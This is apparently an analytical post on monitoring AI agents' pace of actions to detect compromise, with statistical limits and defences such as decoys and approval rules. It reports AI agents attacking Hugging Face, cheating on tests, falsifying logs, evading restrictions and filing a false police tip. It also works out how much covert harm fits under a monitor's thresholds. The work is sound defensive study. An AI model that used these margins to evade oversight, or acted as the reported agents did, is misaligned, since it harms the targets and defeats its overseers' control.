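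The third alert concerned the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own systems and came almost six days after the last recorded action against Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the identity-related calls as unusual but doesn't say whether it means their number, type or source. A service that hands out software packages presumably has little reason to make many such calls, so a rule about which calls it may make could have worked without counting them. The agents continued while staff investigated. According to OpenAI's log, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, at 14:43 UTC, nearly three hours before responders began to stop the runs.

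OpenAI did not learn from any of these alerts that its agents had attacked another company. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it found out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

OpenAI is now adding alarms for network volume and more monitoring of its agents' reasoning. It estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, but it makes no similar claim for the volume alarms.

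### Longer reasoning and harder tasks

OpenAI also found that agents set to a higher reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the message board. The company had chosen the setting, so this doesn't show that misbehaving made agents reason for longer. OpenAI's explanation is that longer runs gave agents more chances to probe their surroundings and find the board.

Difficulty also played a large part. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

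In this test, agents were most likely to cheat on hard tasks, which are usually a harmless explanation for a long session. An operator who saw an agent struggle for hours could not have concluded that it was cheating, but would have had good reason to check what it was doing.

### How fast was the attack?

Hugging Face later recovered a record of the agents' actions. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the first action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), a replay of the attack, gives a total of 17,613 actions, an average of 163 an hour over 107.8 hours.

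The daily counts varied widely around the average. The counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). They add up to Hugging Face's total, and the replay also shows a spike on the third day.

| Date | Recovered actions | Hours covered | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21.5 | 175 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 24 | 47 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 24 | 320 |
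| 12 July | 3,892 | 24 | 162 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 14.2 | 79 |

These rates are lower than Hugging Face's description of the attack as "machine speed" might suggest. The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues studied made 1.2 tool calls per step, and a step with their median generation time and mean tool time would last about 22 seconds. One such agent working without a break would make roughly 200 calls an hour, which is slightly more than the average rate in the recovered record of the whole attack.

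Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack, which comes to an average of 25 recovered actions each over four and a half days. Each agent certainly did more, because the record covers only part of its activity. Still, these figures don't suggest that any one agent worked unusually fast.

The message board was busier, with agents sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 July and the end of 13 July, or over 500 an hour. Traffic also peaked on 11 July. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, so the normal number of messages between them was zero. Anyone who recognized a single message as communication between agents would not have needed to measure the rate. But a detector that didn't read the messages' content would have registered only requests to a service that the agents were supposed to use.

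AWS suggests an alert when tool calls reach three times their normal rate. Whether the busiest day, 11 July, would have triggered that alert depends on the baseline. The rate that day was nearly seven times that of 10 July, but only 1.8 times that of 9 July. Neither day would have been a proper baseline, because the attack was already under way.

Comparing the agents with one another might have failed too. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, so an agent taking part would have looked much like the others there. It might have stood out only if the operator had compared it with the thousands of agents that never found the board.

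The pace was also a poor guide to which days mattered. Activity was lowest on 10 July, when it fell by almost three-quarters from the day before, but that morning an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials to the board, where all the other agents could get them. Agents copied some of Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July, when the pace had fallen to a quarter of its peak. Wijk and colleagues attribute the decline partly to many runs having ended, so a drop in activity did not mean the remaining agents had become less dangerous.

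### What Hugging Face could see at the time

Hugging Face compiled these counts after the attack by matching its own logs with many of the agents' logs, which it retrieved from an outside computer the agents had used as a base. No monitor at Hugging Face had this record during the attack. The agents did not enter its production systems until 11 July, so Hugging Face could not see most of the 4,914 actions from the first two days, which made up 28% of the total.

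The total depends on how an analyst divides the activity. Hugging Face grouped the 17,613 actions into about 6,280 clusters, and counting clusters instead of actions would cut the average from 163 an hour to 58. The agents had also encoded some of the evidence, which made it unreadable at first. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators later recovered. A live monitor could have counted the encoded messages without reading them, but it would first have had to pick them out from ordinary traffic.

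According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted through warnings from the company's security tools, and the correlation between those warnings exposed the attack. Hugging Face does not say that a high action rate revealed the agents.

The security tools produced warnings, but people were slow to receive them, and accounts differ on why. According to noze, nobody raised the warnings' priority, so the full picture did not emerge during the attack. techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system connected the warnings but failed to alert the on-call team. The attack's busiest day was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

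The individual signals were weak. SANS, which trains security staff, describes the agents' early exploration as low-confidence probes, each too minor to trigger an escalation. Most of the agents' actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face explains that these failures hid the few actions that succeeded, in passages of its timeline quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. A cumulative sum can add up weak signals, but these were spread over several systems, and a separate monitor on each would have picked up only the signals from that system.

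Two narrower measures might have worked better than the overall action rate. From 11 July, a program that the agents had left on Hugging Face's servers checked for new instructions every five seconds. Each server running it made 720 checks an hour, more than four times the average rate of all the recovered actions. The malware detector of Oprea and colleagues used this kind of regularity, but only in connections to unfamiliar websites, whereas this program was checking a dataset on Hugging Face's own public platform.

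The other measure is the number of refused operations. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys. The agents were inside for roughly two and a half days, so 84 refusals would barely change any count of total activity. But if the servers involved rarely or never attempt such operations in normal use, a separate count of refusals could have raised an alarm after the first few.

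Counting calls has one advantage over reading commands, because some of the agents tried to falsify the record of what they did. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent succeeded, on a small scale, in making the record show a different command from the one it ran. (OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use.) This would not have deceived a monitor that only counted calls, since swapping one command for another doesn't change the number of calls or their timing.

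Pace could have helped Hugging Face detect the attack, mainly through the five-second checks and the refusals. But according to the company, it detected the attack through a combination of different warnings.

### An espionage campaign at several requests a second

The attack with the clearest rate signal happened a year earlier. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used the company's model Claude to break into other organizations. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work. According to Anthropic, at its peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human hacker could match. The company first reported thousands of requests per second but later corrected the figure.

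Two requests a second would be 7,200 an hour, about 44 times the average in the recovered record of the Hugging Face attack. The comparison is rough because it sets a peak against an average over several days, but it shows how much the pace of AI-run attacks can vary.

A target that saw several requests a second from one account could reasonably conclude that no person was typing them. That would be useful evidence on an employee's account, but much weaker evidence on an account that software normally uses. About 36 ordinary coding agents working in parallel, at roughly 200 calls an hour each, would also reach two calls a second.

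The number of requests the AI made per human decision may have been more unusual than its speed. Anthropic estimates that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. A campaign with 3,000 requests and five human decisions would average 600 requests per decision. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, only one user request in a hundred led to 113 or more tool calls. A high ratio is probably a weaker warning sign now that developers routinely leave agents to work alone for hours or days.

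Anthropic mentions the request rate to show how much work the AI did, not to explain how it discovered the campaign. Pace could have raised the alarm, especially at the targets, but there is no evidence that it did. The case also differs from that of a compromised agent because Claude was doing what its users asked, and those users were the attackers. If Anthropic had built a baseline from their earlier sessions, the attack might have counted as normal behaviour.

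### Incidents with only a few wrong actions

Other incidents involved so little activity that a pacing monitor would have had almost nothing to measure. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to news coverage that October.

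Monitoring the agent's pace could not have caught the tip, because filling in a web form takes only a few clicks and some typing, which are routine for a browsing agent. If the agent's other sessions averaged 50 actions and this one had 53, no sensible threshold would have flagged it. A rule that held every form submitted to a real government website until a person approved it would have caught the tip at any pace, but applying that rule requires knowing where the form is going, which a record of pace does not include.

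Some of the other actions in Anthropic's report might have left a trace. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which makes a session longer. A monitor could count the actions an agent takes after a refusal, but this would raise many false alarms, because errors are routine and an agent that tries something else after one is usually doing its job.

Such incidents are even harder to find because they are rare. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack and found three in which a model had reached the open internet and compromised real organizations. Two of the organizations had not noticed. A monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have flagged two or three of these runs and about 1,410 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 590 would have been real.

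In another set of 122 agent runs, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, spread across ten of the runs. With 8.2% of the runs affected, the same monitor would have had a precision of about 88%, so rarity would not have been the obstacle. Reaching 80% recall would have been difficult, though, because the affected runs averaged only about two unsanctioned actions each.

Suppose a normal run has 100 actions, with a standard deviation of 50, and an affected run has 102. If the counts are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.51, barely better than guessing. Averaging all ten affected runs would not help much, since the difference would still be only about an eighth of a standard error. The unsanctioned actions were too few to raise an alarm by their number alone. An agent that spent many steps preparing for each one might have been easier to detect, but only because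 of the preparation.

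## How much harm can an agent do at its normal pace?

The false tip to the Philadelphia police took too few actions for any pacing monitor to detect. Intrusion-detection research showed long ago that harmful activity can resemble normal activity, so the important question is how much harm an agent can do within its normal range. There is a statistical limit for harms that take many actions but none for harms that take one, and the limit is tight only if the operator knows the agent's normal rate very accurately.

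### Extra actions on top of a known rate

Suppose an agent averages 20 actions an hour, its actions follow a Poisson process, and the operator knows the rate exactly. In 100 hours the agent should take 2,000 actions, with a standard deviation of about 45, so a margin of two standard deviations is about 89 extra actions. In 10,000 hours it should take 200,000, and the margin is about 894. Watching for 100 times as long makes the margin only 10 times as large, so the extra activity that fits within it falls from 0.89 actions an hour to 0.09.

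An agent inside the margin can still be detected. If the operator set the alarm at 89 extra actions, an agent that added exactly 89 would trigger it about half the time, compared with about 2.3% for a normal agent.

Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*, proved a general version of this limit. They considered a sender who adds packets to someone else's network traffic while a watcher sees only the times at which packets pass. If the normal traffic is a Poisson process whose rate, λ, the watcher knows, the number of packets the sender can hide over a time T grows only in proportion to √(λT). If the number added grows faster than that, a watcher who counts packets will detect the additions almost every time once T is long enough. This holds however the sender times the packets, which makes it the useful part of the theorem for defenders.

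The paper's definition of "hidden" is stricter than a margin of two standard deviations. The watcher's false-positive rate and miss rate must add up to almost 1, the sum that random guessing gives. If the sum must be at least 0.9, the paper's formula guarantees concealment for only about 6 extra actions in 100 hours, or 63 in 10,000 hours.

The theorem is one of a family of results called the square-root law of covert communication, best known from radio. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains the law with the example of a watcher who measures the total power received over n time slots. Background noise makes that total vary by an amount proportional to √n, so a hidden signal's total power can't grow faster than √n without becoming detectable. The watcher must know the average noise power, just as the operator must know the agent's normal rate.

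Soltani and colleagues extended their result to less regular traffic, but they assumed that the gaps between packets are independent and follow a known distribution. An agent's gaps are usually not independent. If bursts make the variance four times the mean, as in the earlier example of an agent opening files in groups, the two margins double to about 179 and 1,789 actions.

### When the normal rate is uncertain

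If the operator knows an agent's normal rate only to within 10%, an agent that normally takes 20 actions an hour could take 22 without its total looking wrong. Observing it for longer doesn't help, because the margin of error grows in proportion to the total.

| Hours observed | Margin if the rate is known exactly | Per hour | Margin if the rate is known to within 10% | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
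| 100 | 89 | 0.89 | 200 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 283 | 0.28 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 894 | 0.09 | 20,000 | 2 |

The last two columns leave out random variation, which matters less than the 10% error after about 20 hours.

Radio researchers found the same effect. According to *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016), earlier work had shown that the square-root law can fail when the watcher is unsure of the noise power, so a sender can keep transmitting covertly at a steady rate. That work assumed the worst noise level for the watcher. The 2016 paper accounted for how likely each noise level was and got significantly different results.

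A watcher may also be able to reduce the uncertainty. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) describes a watcher who measures the noise accurately when nobody is transmitting. Similarly, an operator could measure an agent's rate during a period when they are confident it is working normally. Two weeks of such data would give the rate to within about 2.4% if the counts are Poisson, or 4.9% for the bursty agent.

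More data reduces only the sampling error. If next month's tasks are harder or a new tool needs more calls, the old rate will be wrong, no matter how precisely the operator measured it. Given how much such changes affect agents, 10% is probably optimistic. If an agent has had the wrong goal since deployment, the operator has no period of uncompromised behavior to measure. The limits also assume that an attacker can't alter the measurements, but planted text can directly change some of them, such as the length of tool results.

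### Small changes under continuous monitoring

Operators don't usually know when a compromise might begin, so they monitor continuously, for example with a cumulative sum test. In the standard theory, the test's delay in detecting a given change grows only logarithmically with the average time between false alarms. An operator can therefore make false alarms much rarer without detecting real changes much later.

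Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, show that this trade-off no longer holds if the attacker knows the false-alarm setting and makes a small enough change. The delay can then be of the same order as the time between false alarms, which makes the alarm little more useful than a false one.

Their formulas give approximate delays for an agent that normally makes 20 calls an hour. Suppose the monitor averages one false alarm in 25,000 hours and the operator has tuned it to the exact size of the increase. It would detect a 50% increase in about 5 hours, a 5% increase in about 9 days and a 1% increase in about 100 days. Over those 100 days, the 1% increase would add about 480 calls. An undetected 50% increase would add that many in two days.

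This is close to a worst case for the operator, since few attackers would know the alarm settings. But it also favors the operator by assuming that the normal rate is known exactly and that counts are independent.

### Hidden damage in control systems

Engineers have studied a similar trade-off in machinery run by automatic controllers. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) examines how much an attacker who replaces the commands sent to a machine can worsen the controller's estimates while staying hard to detect. The controller checks for attacks using noisy sensor readings.

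They measured detectability by a number, ε, which limits how quickly the false-positive rate of the best possible detector can fall as readings accumulate, while its recall stays above a set level. For a machine with one sensor, the attack can increase the controller's average squared error by at most δ − 1, where

δ = 1 + 2ε + ln δ

and the error is measured relative to the normal variance of the controller's prediction errors. If ε is 0.1, the maximum increase is about 0.77. If ε is 0.01, it is about 0.21. If ε is zero, the attack is undetectable, but it also does no damage.

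The result covers every possible detector, but it assumes a linear system whose behaviour doesn't change over time, normally distributed noise, and an attacker who knows the system and its intended commands. A small ε doesn't hide an attack permanently. At ε = 0.01, the false-positive rate could fall to roughly 1 in 22,000 after 1,000 readings. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) uses a stricter standard, under which no detector may beat guessing by more than a fixed amount, however long it runs. It reports that attacks on a large class of nonlinear systems can meet this standard.

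An attack that a pacing monitor can't detect can still do damage, because the monitor measures how many actions an agent takes and when, while the harm depends on what those actions do. In the machine, by contrast, an undetectable attack does no damage, because the damage is an error in something the sensors measure and so has to affect the readings.

### Harms that need many actions

Keeping an agent at its normal pace slows an attacker down if the harm requires many actions. Suppose an attacker wants an agent to copy 10,000 documents, one per action, on top of its usual 20 actions an hour. At 200 copies an hour, the job would take about two days. If the operator knows the normal rate to within 10%, the agent can make only two extra copies an hour without exceeding that margin, and the job takes 5,000 hours, or about seven months. If the operator knew the rate exactly and the agent's actions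 followed a Poisson distribution, keeping the total number of actions within two standard deviations of the expected total would stretch the job to about 143 years.

Scanning a network would also be slow. At two extra connections an hour, an agent would need about three weeks to check 1,000 machines. The delay only postpones the harm unless the stolen information goes out of date, someone repairs the weakness, or another kind of monitoring finds the agent first.

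Resource theft, such as running an outsider's computing jobs on a company's servers, also needs volume. The closest theoretical work is *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026), which considers extra jobs slipped into a server's queue. The watcher sees either how many jobs the server completes in each busy period or how long the period lasts. Either way, the number of jobs that can stay hidden follows the square-root law, and the paper argues that the count is at least as informative as the duration. The analysis covers one server and extra jobs that arrive as a Poisson process, so it is only weak evidence that counting an agent's actions might be at least as useful as timing them.

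These limits apply to the number of actions, which may be a poor measure of harm. A single database query can return one record or a million. The limits also apply only to extra actions. If an agent neglects its assigned work and spends the same 20 actions an hour on something harmful, the total doesn't change, so a monitor that counts actions won't detect it, although somebody may notice that the work is missing.

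The total margin also grows with the number of agents. If 100 agents each have a margin of two actions an hour, together they could copy the 10,000 documents in 50 hours.

### Harms that need one action

Making a fraudulent payment, deleting a backup or planting a flaw in a program may take only one action, so an attacker loses nothing by keeping to the agent's normal pace. An agent that pays 20 invoices an hour makes about 175,000 payments a year, and sending one of them to the wrong account doesn't change that total.

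If compromised and normal sessions have the same distribution of counts and times, a pacing monitor's AUROC is 0.5, and its recall equals its false-positive rate at every threshold. To catch 80% of the compromised sessions, it would have to flag 80% of the normal ones. More data or a better statistical test would make no difference.

Some of these harms require preparation, which can leave a trace. An agent might have to search for the backup before deleting it, or try several passwords. But many agents already have the access they need to do their jobs. For example, an agent that maintains a payment system can plant a flaw in it during an ordinary edit.

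A single action can also enable a larger harm elsewhere. If an outsider later uses the planted flaw to copy thousands of customer records, the surge in activity will appear in the payment system's logs, while the agent's own log will still show one normal edit.

### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone built into a model, usually through its training data or its weights (the numbers that determine how it works). The model acts normally until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. Until then, monitoring the agent's behaviour can't reveal the backdoor, whether the monitor tracks pacing or checks everything the agent writes.

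Long testing may not reveal a backdoor. If the trigger appears by chance in one of every 100,000 sessions, it has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 test sessions. If an attacker chose an unusual trigger, it might never appear by accident.

While a backdoor is dormant, the baseline still reflects the agent's uncompromised behavior, unlike when a wrong goal has been affecting the agent since deployment. If the trigger starts a mass copying operation, the change in pace could be as visible as in any other attack, but the baseline won't help detect a single bad payment.

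Memory poisoning, which Leong tested, can cause a comparable delay without changing the model. According to Chu, a corrupted memory can influence an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly when the text enters the memory or when it takes effect. Chu found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions or wait for a trigger. But the same survey mentions BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of eight ways to plant backdoors in language models, so the gap seems to be in tests of complete agents.

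### Training against a monitored signal

A signal can also lose its value if developers train a model against it. Written reasoning is the best-documented example. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* calls it a promising way to catch reward hacking and shows a coding agent whose reasoning revealed that it was reward hacking.

If developers penalize a model for describing shortcuts in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and training rewards both equally.

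Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analyzed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so a monitor that relied on those mentions could have caught at most about 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, hacking-related words stayed about as common, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the drop.

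Google's evidence is about the words in a model's reasoning, so applying it to pacing is an inference, which seems strongest for reasoning length. If a developer penalized unusually long reasoning, whether to prevent misbehaviour or to save money, a model could learn to write less without changing its goal. Reasoning length would then be less informative for monitoring.

Tool calls should be harder to spoil as a signal in this way when the harm takes many actions. Even if a model leaves a sentence out of its reasoning, it still has to make the calls to copy 10,000 documents one at a time. When the harm takes only one action, tool calls gave little signal to begin with.

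Pacing may become more attractive to developers as a warning sign as other signals weaken. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on its tests of models before release. Developers could weaken the pacing signal too if they trained models to avoid pacing alerts. Choosing the version of an agent that raises the fewest alerts could have a similar effect, even without further training, because it would favour both versions that behave well and versions that misbehave without changing pace.

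## What should an operator do when an agent's pace changes?

Because compromised sessions are rare, an operator who shut down every agent flagged for its pace would mostly be stopping normal work. Staff can collect more evidence to tell which alerts are real, but a compromised agent can do damage in the meantime. The operator therefore has to judge how much each piece of evidence is worth and what the agent may keep doing while staff collect it.

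### Weighing an alert

A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of compromised sessions that show it, divided by the share of normal sessions that do. If two signals are independent, the operator can multiply their ratios:

odds after the evidence = odds before × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

In the earlier example, one session in 1,000 is compromised, and a pacing alert with a ratio of 80 raises the probability of compromise to about 7%. Suppose the operator then finds that the agent has emailed an address the company has never used. If this happens in 50% of compromised sessions and 1% of normal ones, its ratio is 50, and the odds of compromise rise to 4,000 to 999, a probability of about 80%.

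Counting sessions gives the same answer. In that example, an unfamiliar address appears in 4 of the 8 real alerts and 1 of the 100 false ones, so 4 of the 5 alerts with both signals are real.

Now suppose the second signal is a burst of tool errors, which also appears in 50% of compromised sessions and 1% of normal ones. A hard task can cause both errors and an unusual pace, so errors might appear in 25 of the 100 false alerts. That leaves 4 real alerts and 25 false ones, so the probability of compromise is only 14%. Among sessions with an unusual pace, errors are twice as common in compromised sessions as in normal ones, not 50 times as common. To avoid overestimating the probability of compromise, an operator can measure how often the second signal appears in past false alerts instead of in all normal sessions.

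Finding no unfamiliar address is also weak evidence that a session has not been compromised, because half of the compromised sessions in the example contain none. It lowers the probability of compromise only from 7.4% to 3.9%.

### What to check first

It makes sense to start with the checks that are quick, need no private content and explain the most false alerts.

1. **Recent deployments and settings.** Compare the model, prompt, tools and reasoning effort with those in the baseline. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises government bodies to monitor changes in an agent's operating environment, including its constraints and authorisations, as well as its behaviour.
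2. **Provider status.** See whether the token counts changed or only the times, and whether other agents using the same provider slowed down too.
3. **Task mix.** Look for harder requests, a new type of work, or several questions in one prompt.
4. **Tools and data.** List the tools, files and outside addresses that the agent used, and compare them with what the user asked for. AWS suggests adding warnings from its other security services, which look for calls from unexpected regions and unusual access to sensitive data.
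5. **Content of the trace.** Read what the agent read just before its pace changed, in case it contains planted instructions, and then what the agent did next.

The operator can also use a likelihood ratio to weigh a harmless explanation. Suppose 40% of false alerts come within a day of a software update but only 5% of real ones do, because most attackers don't know the release schedule. If an alert follows an update, the operator can divide the odds that it is real by eight, which lowers the probability from 7.4% to about 1%. For an alert at any other time, the probability rises only to about 11%.

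An operator should sometimes keep investigating after finding a harmless cause. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a scenario in which a small software flaw makes a group of agents keep replanning their work. Tool calls and messages multiply until the system is overloaded. One agent then picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions to the others. The flaw would fully explain the original alert, but the agents would still be compromised.

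The agencies also recommend using several independent monitors to compare agents' reports with system logs, and preventing agents from writing to those logs. These safeguards matter most for the last two checks, since a compromised agent may misreport what it did.

If an agent can make payments or delete data, the operator should restrict its access before working through the list. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets while staff were still investigating an alert.

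### Decoys and approved lists

Pace is least informative when a harmful action replaces a normal one, such as a payment to the wrong account. A useful second signal would therefore depend on where the agent sends things or what it accesses. A language model can provide this signal by comparing the agent's actions with the user's request, as Meta's AlignmentCheck does. Decoys and lists of approved destinations can also provide it and are cheaper.

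Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, tested a system that checks every tool call before it runs. It has three parts:

- three fake tools with names such as "export all user data", which do nothing except return an error
- five fake credentials, including a password and an API key, which should never appear in a legitimate call
- lists of approved bank accounts, email domains and web addresses

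The checks add less than 50 milliseconds to each call and need no extra language model. Rassul and Rashid ran AgentShield more than 6,800 times on AgentDojo, using 176 attack prompts in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. The table shows the main test, with 512 attacks on each model.

| Model | Share of all attacks flagged | Successful attacks caught | Fake-tool alarms | Approved-list alarms |
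|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 117 of 129 (90.7%) | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 125 of 125 (100%) | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | Too few to estimate | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | Too few to estimate | 8 | 106 |

AgentShield flagged a low share of all attacks mainly because the models ignored most of the planted instructions, which left it nothing to detect. For an operator who wants to know whether an agent is compromised, the share of successful attacks it catches matters more.

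However, it is unclear what counts as a successful attack. The 129 and 125 successes are about a quarter of the attacks on each model, but elsewhere the paper reports that without AgentShield, the success rate is 10% for GPT-4o-mini and zero for GPT-5-mini. The larger counts may include runs in which the agent obeyed only part of the instructions. If touching a trap was enough to count as obeying, the catch rates would be partly circular.

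The approved lists raised far more alarms than the fake tools. The fake credentials caught nothing in the standard tests, where agents never opened the files containing them. They did catch attacks designed to steal credentials. An operator who installed only the decoys could expect to catch a much smaller share of attacks.

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs on GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested for false alarms. Rassul and Rashid calculate that the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.79%. At that rate and 90.7% recall, the likelihood ratio would be about 115, and an AgentShield alarm plus an independent pacing alert would raise the probability of compromise from 0.1% to 90%. But the 485 runs were 97 tasks repeated five times. Counting each task once raises the upper limit to about 3.8%, which lowers the ratio to 24 and the probability to 66%. In everyday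 use, AgentShield would also raise an alarm for a new supplier missing from the approved list.

Rassul and Rashid also wrote 48 attacks meant to evade AgentShield and ran them about 1,700 times in total. No attack succeeded on GPT-5-mini, and AgentShield detected every successful attack on GPT-4o-mini. It missed five of 17 successful attacks on Llama and two of 24 on DeepSeek. Llama had put spaces in bank account numbers, which broke the comparison with the list, and DeepSeek had put stolen credentials in a field that AgentShield did not check. Some attacks included a warning that a fake tool was a trap, but agents still called the fake tools 87 times.

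An attack that uses real tools and approved recipients gets past all three parts of AgentShield. If an agent emailed a thousand customer records to an approved contact, one at a time, AgentShield would not flag it, but a pacing monitor might flag the volume. AgentShield would flag a single payment to an unapproved account, which a pacing monitor would probably miss, so the two methods should work well together.

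Rassul and Rashid used decoys to train a classifier that detects compromise from an agent's behaviour. They treated sessions that had touched a decoy as examples of compromise and trained the classifier on 30 features, including the number of tool calls. Its F1 score was 0.990 on models it had not seen. Abbasi and colleagues got much weaker results from counts and lengths on the same benchmark, but they tested all kinds of compromise. Rassul and Rashid's classifier only had to recognize the kind that touches a decoy, which may be the most conspicuous.

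Decoys are also available in open-source software. The program in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) comes with five fake tools, including an "admin shell". Their default names are public, so an operator would do well to change them.

A decoy can also catch a normal agent. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) used small models to attack a test server. One model found a real leaked key, so it ignored every decoy and used the key to export the protected records within six requests. After Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a fake one, no attack succeeded in 20 sessions, and the server cut off the attacker in 19. Removing the leaked key without planting a fake one also stopped all 20 attacks, so the fake key improved detection but not prevention.

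In another test, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one, and the server blocked it. The fake key looked useful, whereas AgentShield's tools have names that should give an honest agent no reason to use them. A more tempting decoy may catch more attackers, but it will probably catch more normal agents too. Ghifiardi recommends treating decoy use as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding in ways that are easy to reverse. The test server blocked only the agent that used the fake key, and only for 15 minutes.

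### Choosing a response

An operator should choose a response based on how likely a compromise is and how much harm the response would do if the alert were false.

| Response | Cost if the agent is normal | Effect if the agent is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Log more | Storage and some loss of privacy | Better evidence, but no harm prevented |
| Slow the agent | Work takes longer | Harms that need many actions take longer |
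| Require approval for irreversible actions | Staff time and delays | A reviewer can stop those actions, but others continue |
| Suspend the agent | Work stops, and other systems may fail | New harm stops once the agent loses its access |

Suppose suspending a normal agent wastes $200 of work, while suspending a compromised one prevents $10,000 of damage. If the probability of compromise after a pacing alert alone is 7.4%, suspension prevents $740 of damage on average and wastes $185 of work, so it is worthwhile. If suspending a compromised agent would prevent only $1,000 of damage, the average benefit falls to $74 and the operator should choose a milder response. A second, independent signal that raised the probability to 80% would justify suspension in either case.

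Extra logging uses few enough resources that an operator can start it automatically after every alert. Requiring approval takes more staff time, but operators can limit this by requiring it only in sessions with a pacing alert. If agents send three outside emails in each of 10,000 weekly sessions, reviewing them all would take 30,000 decisions, while reviewing only those from the 108 flagged sessions would take 324.

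Some actions need approval whether or not there has been an alert. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples. They say the operator or designer, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete a user's task. The agent did this without the user's explicit approval and could not undo it. After the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended keeping a person involved to review and approve agents' actions. An operator might not have thought to require approval for changes to a waiting list, though, and a single removal would not have changed the agent's pace.

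Suspension has to remove the agent's access as well as stop the program. AWS warns that an agent whose credentials still work can restart with the same permissions. It advises operators to automate the following sequence:

1. Save the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations as evidence.
2. Revoke its credentials.
3. Tell the systems that depend on the agent to switch to a safe alternative.

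The drawback of saving the evidence first is that the agent can keep acting until it loses its credentials. At 200 calls an hour, a 30-second delay allows one or two more calls. AWS also recommends requiring several people to approve the agent's return to service and testing the whole procedure every quarter.

Staff have little time to design a response during an incident, so it should be planned beforehand. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. It recommends a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, software to enforce those responses, severity scores and drills. The guidance covers agents that act without instruction but excludes those following text planted by an attacker. When a pacing alert occurs, an operator usually can't tell which kind of agent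 is involved, so the same procedure has to work for both.

### Limits that work without an alarm

A rate limit restricts an agent's activity whether or not anyone suspects a compromise. In a common design, the agent earns permission for a fixed number of actions each hour and can save unused permissions up to a maximum, the burst allowance. The most it can do in any period is:

maximum actions = burst allowance + hourly limit × hours

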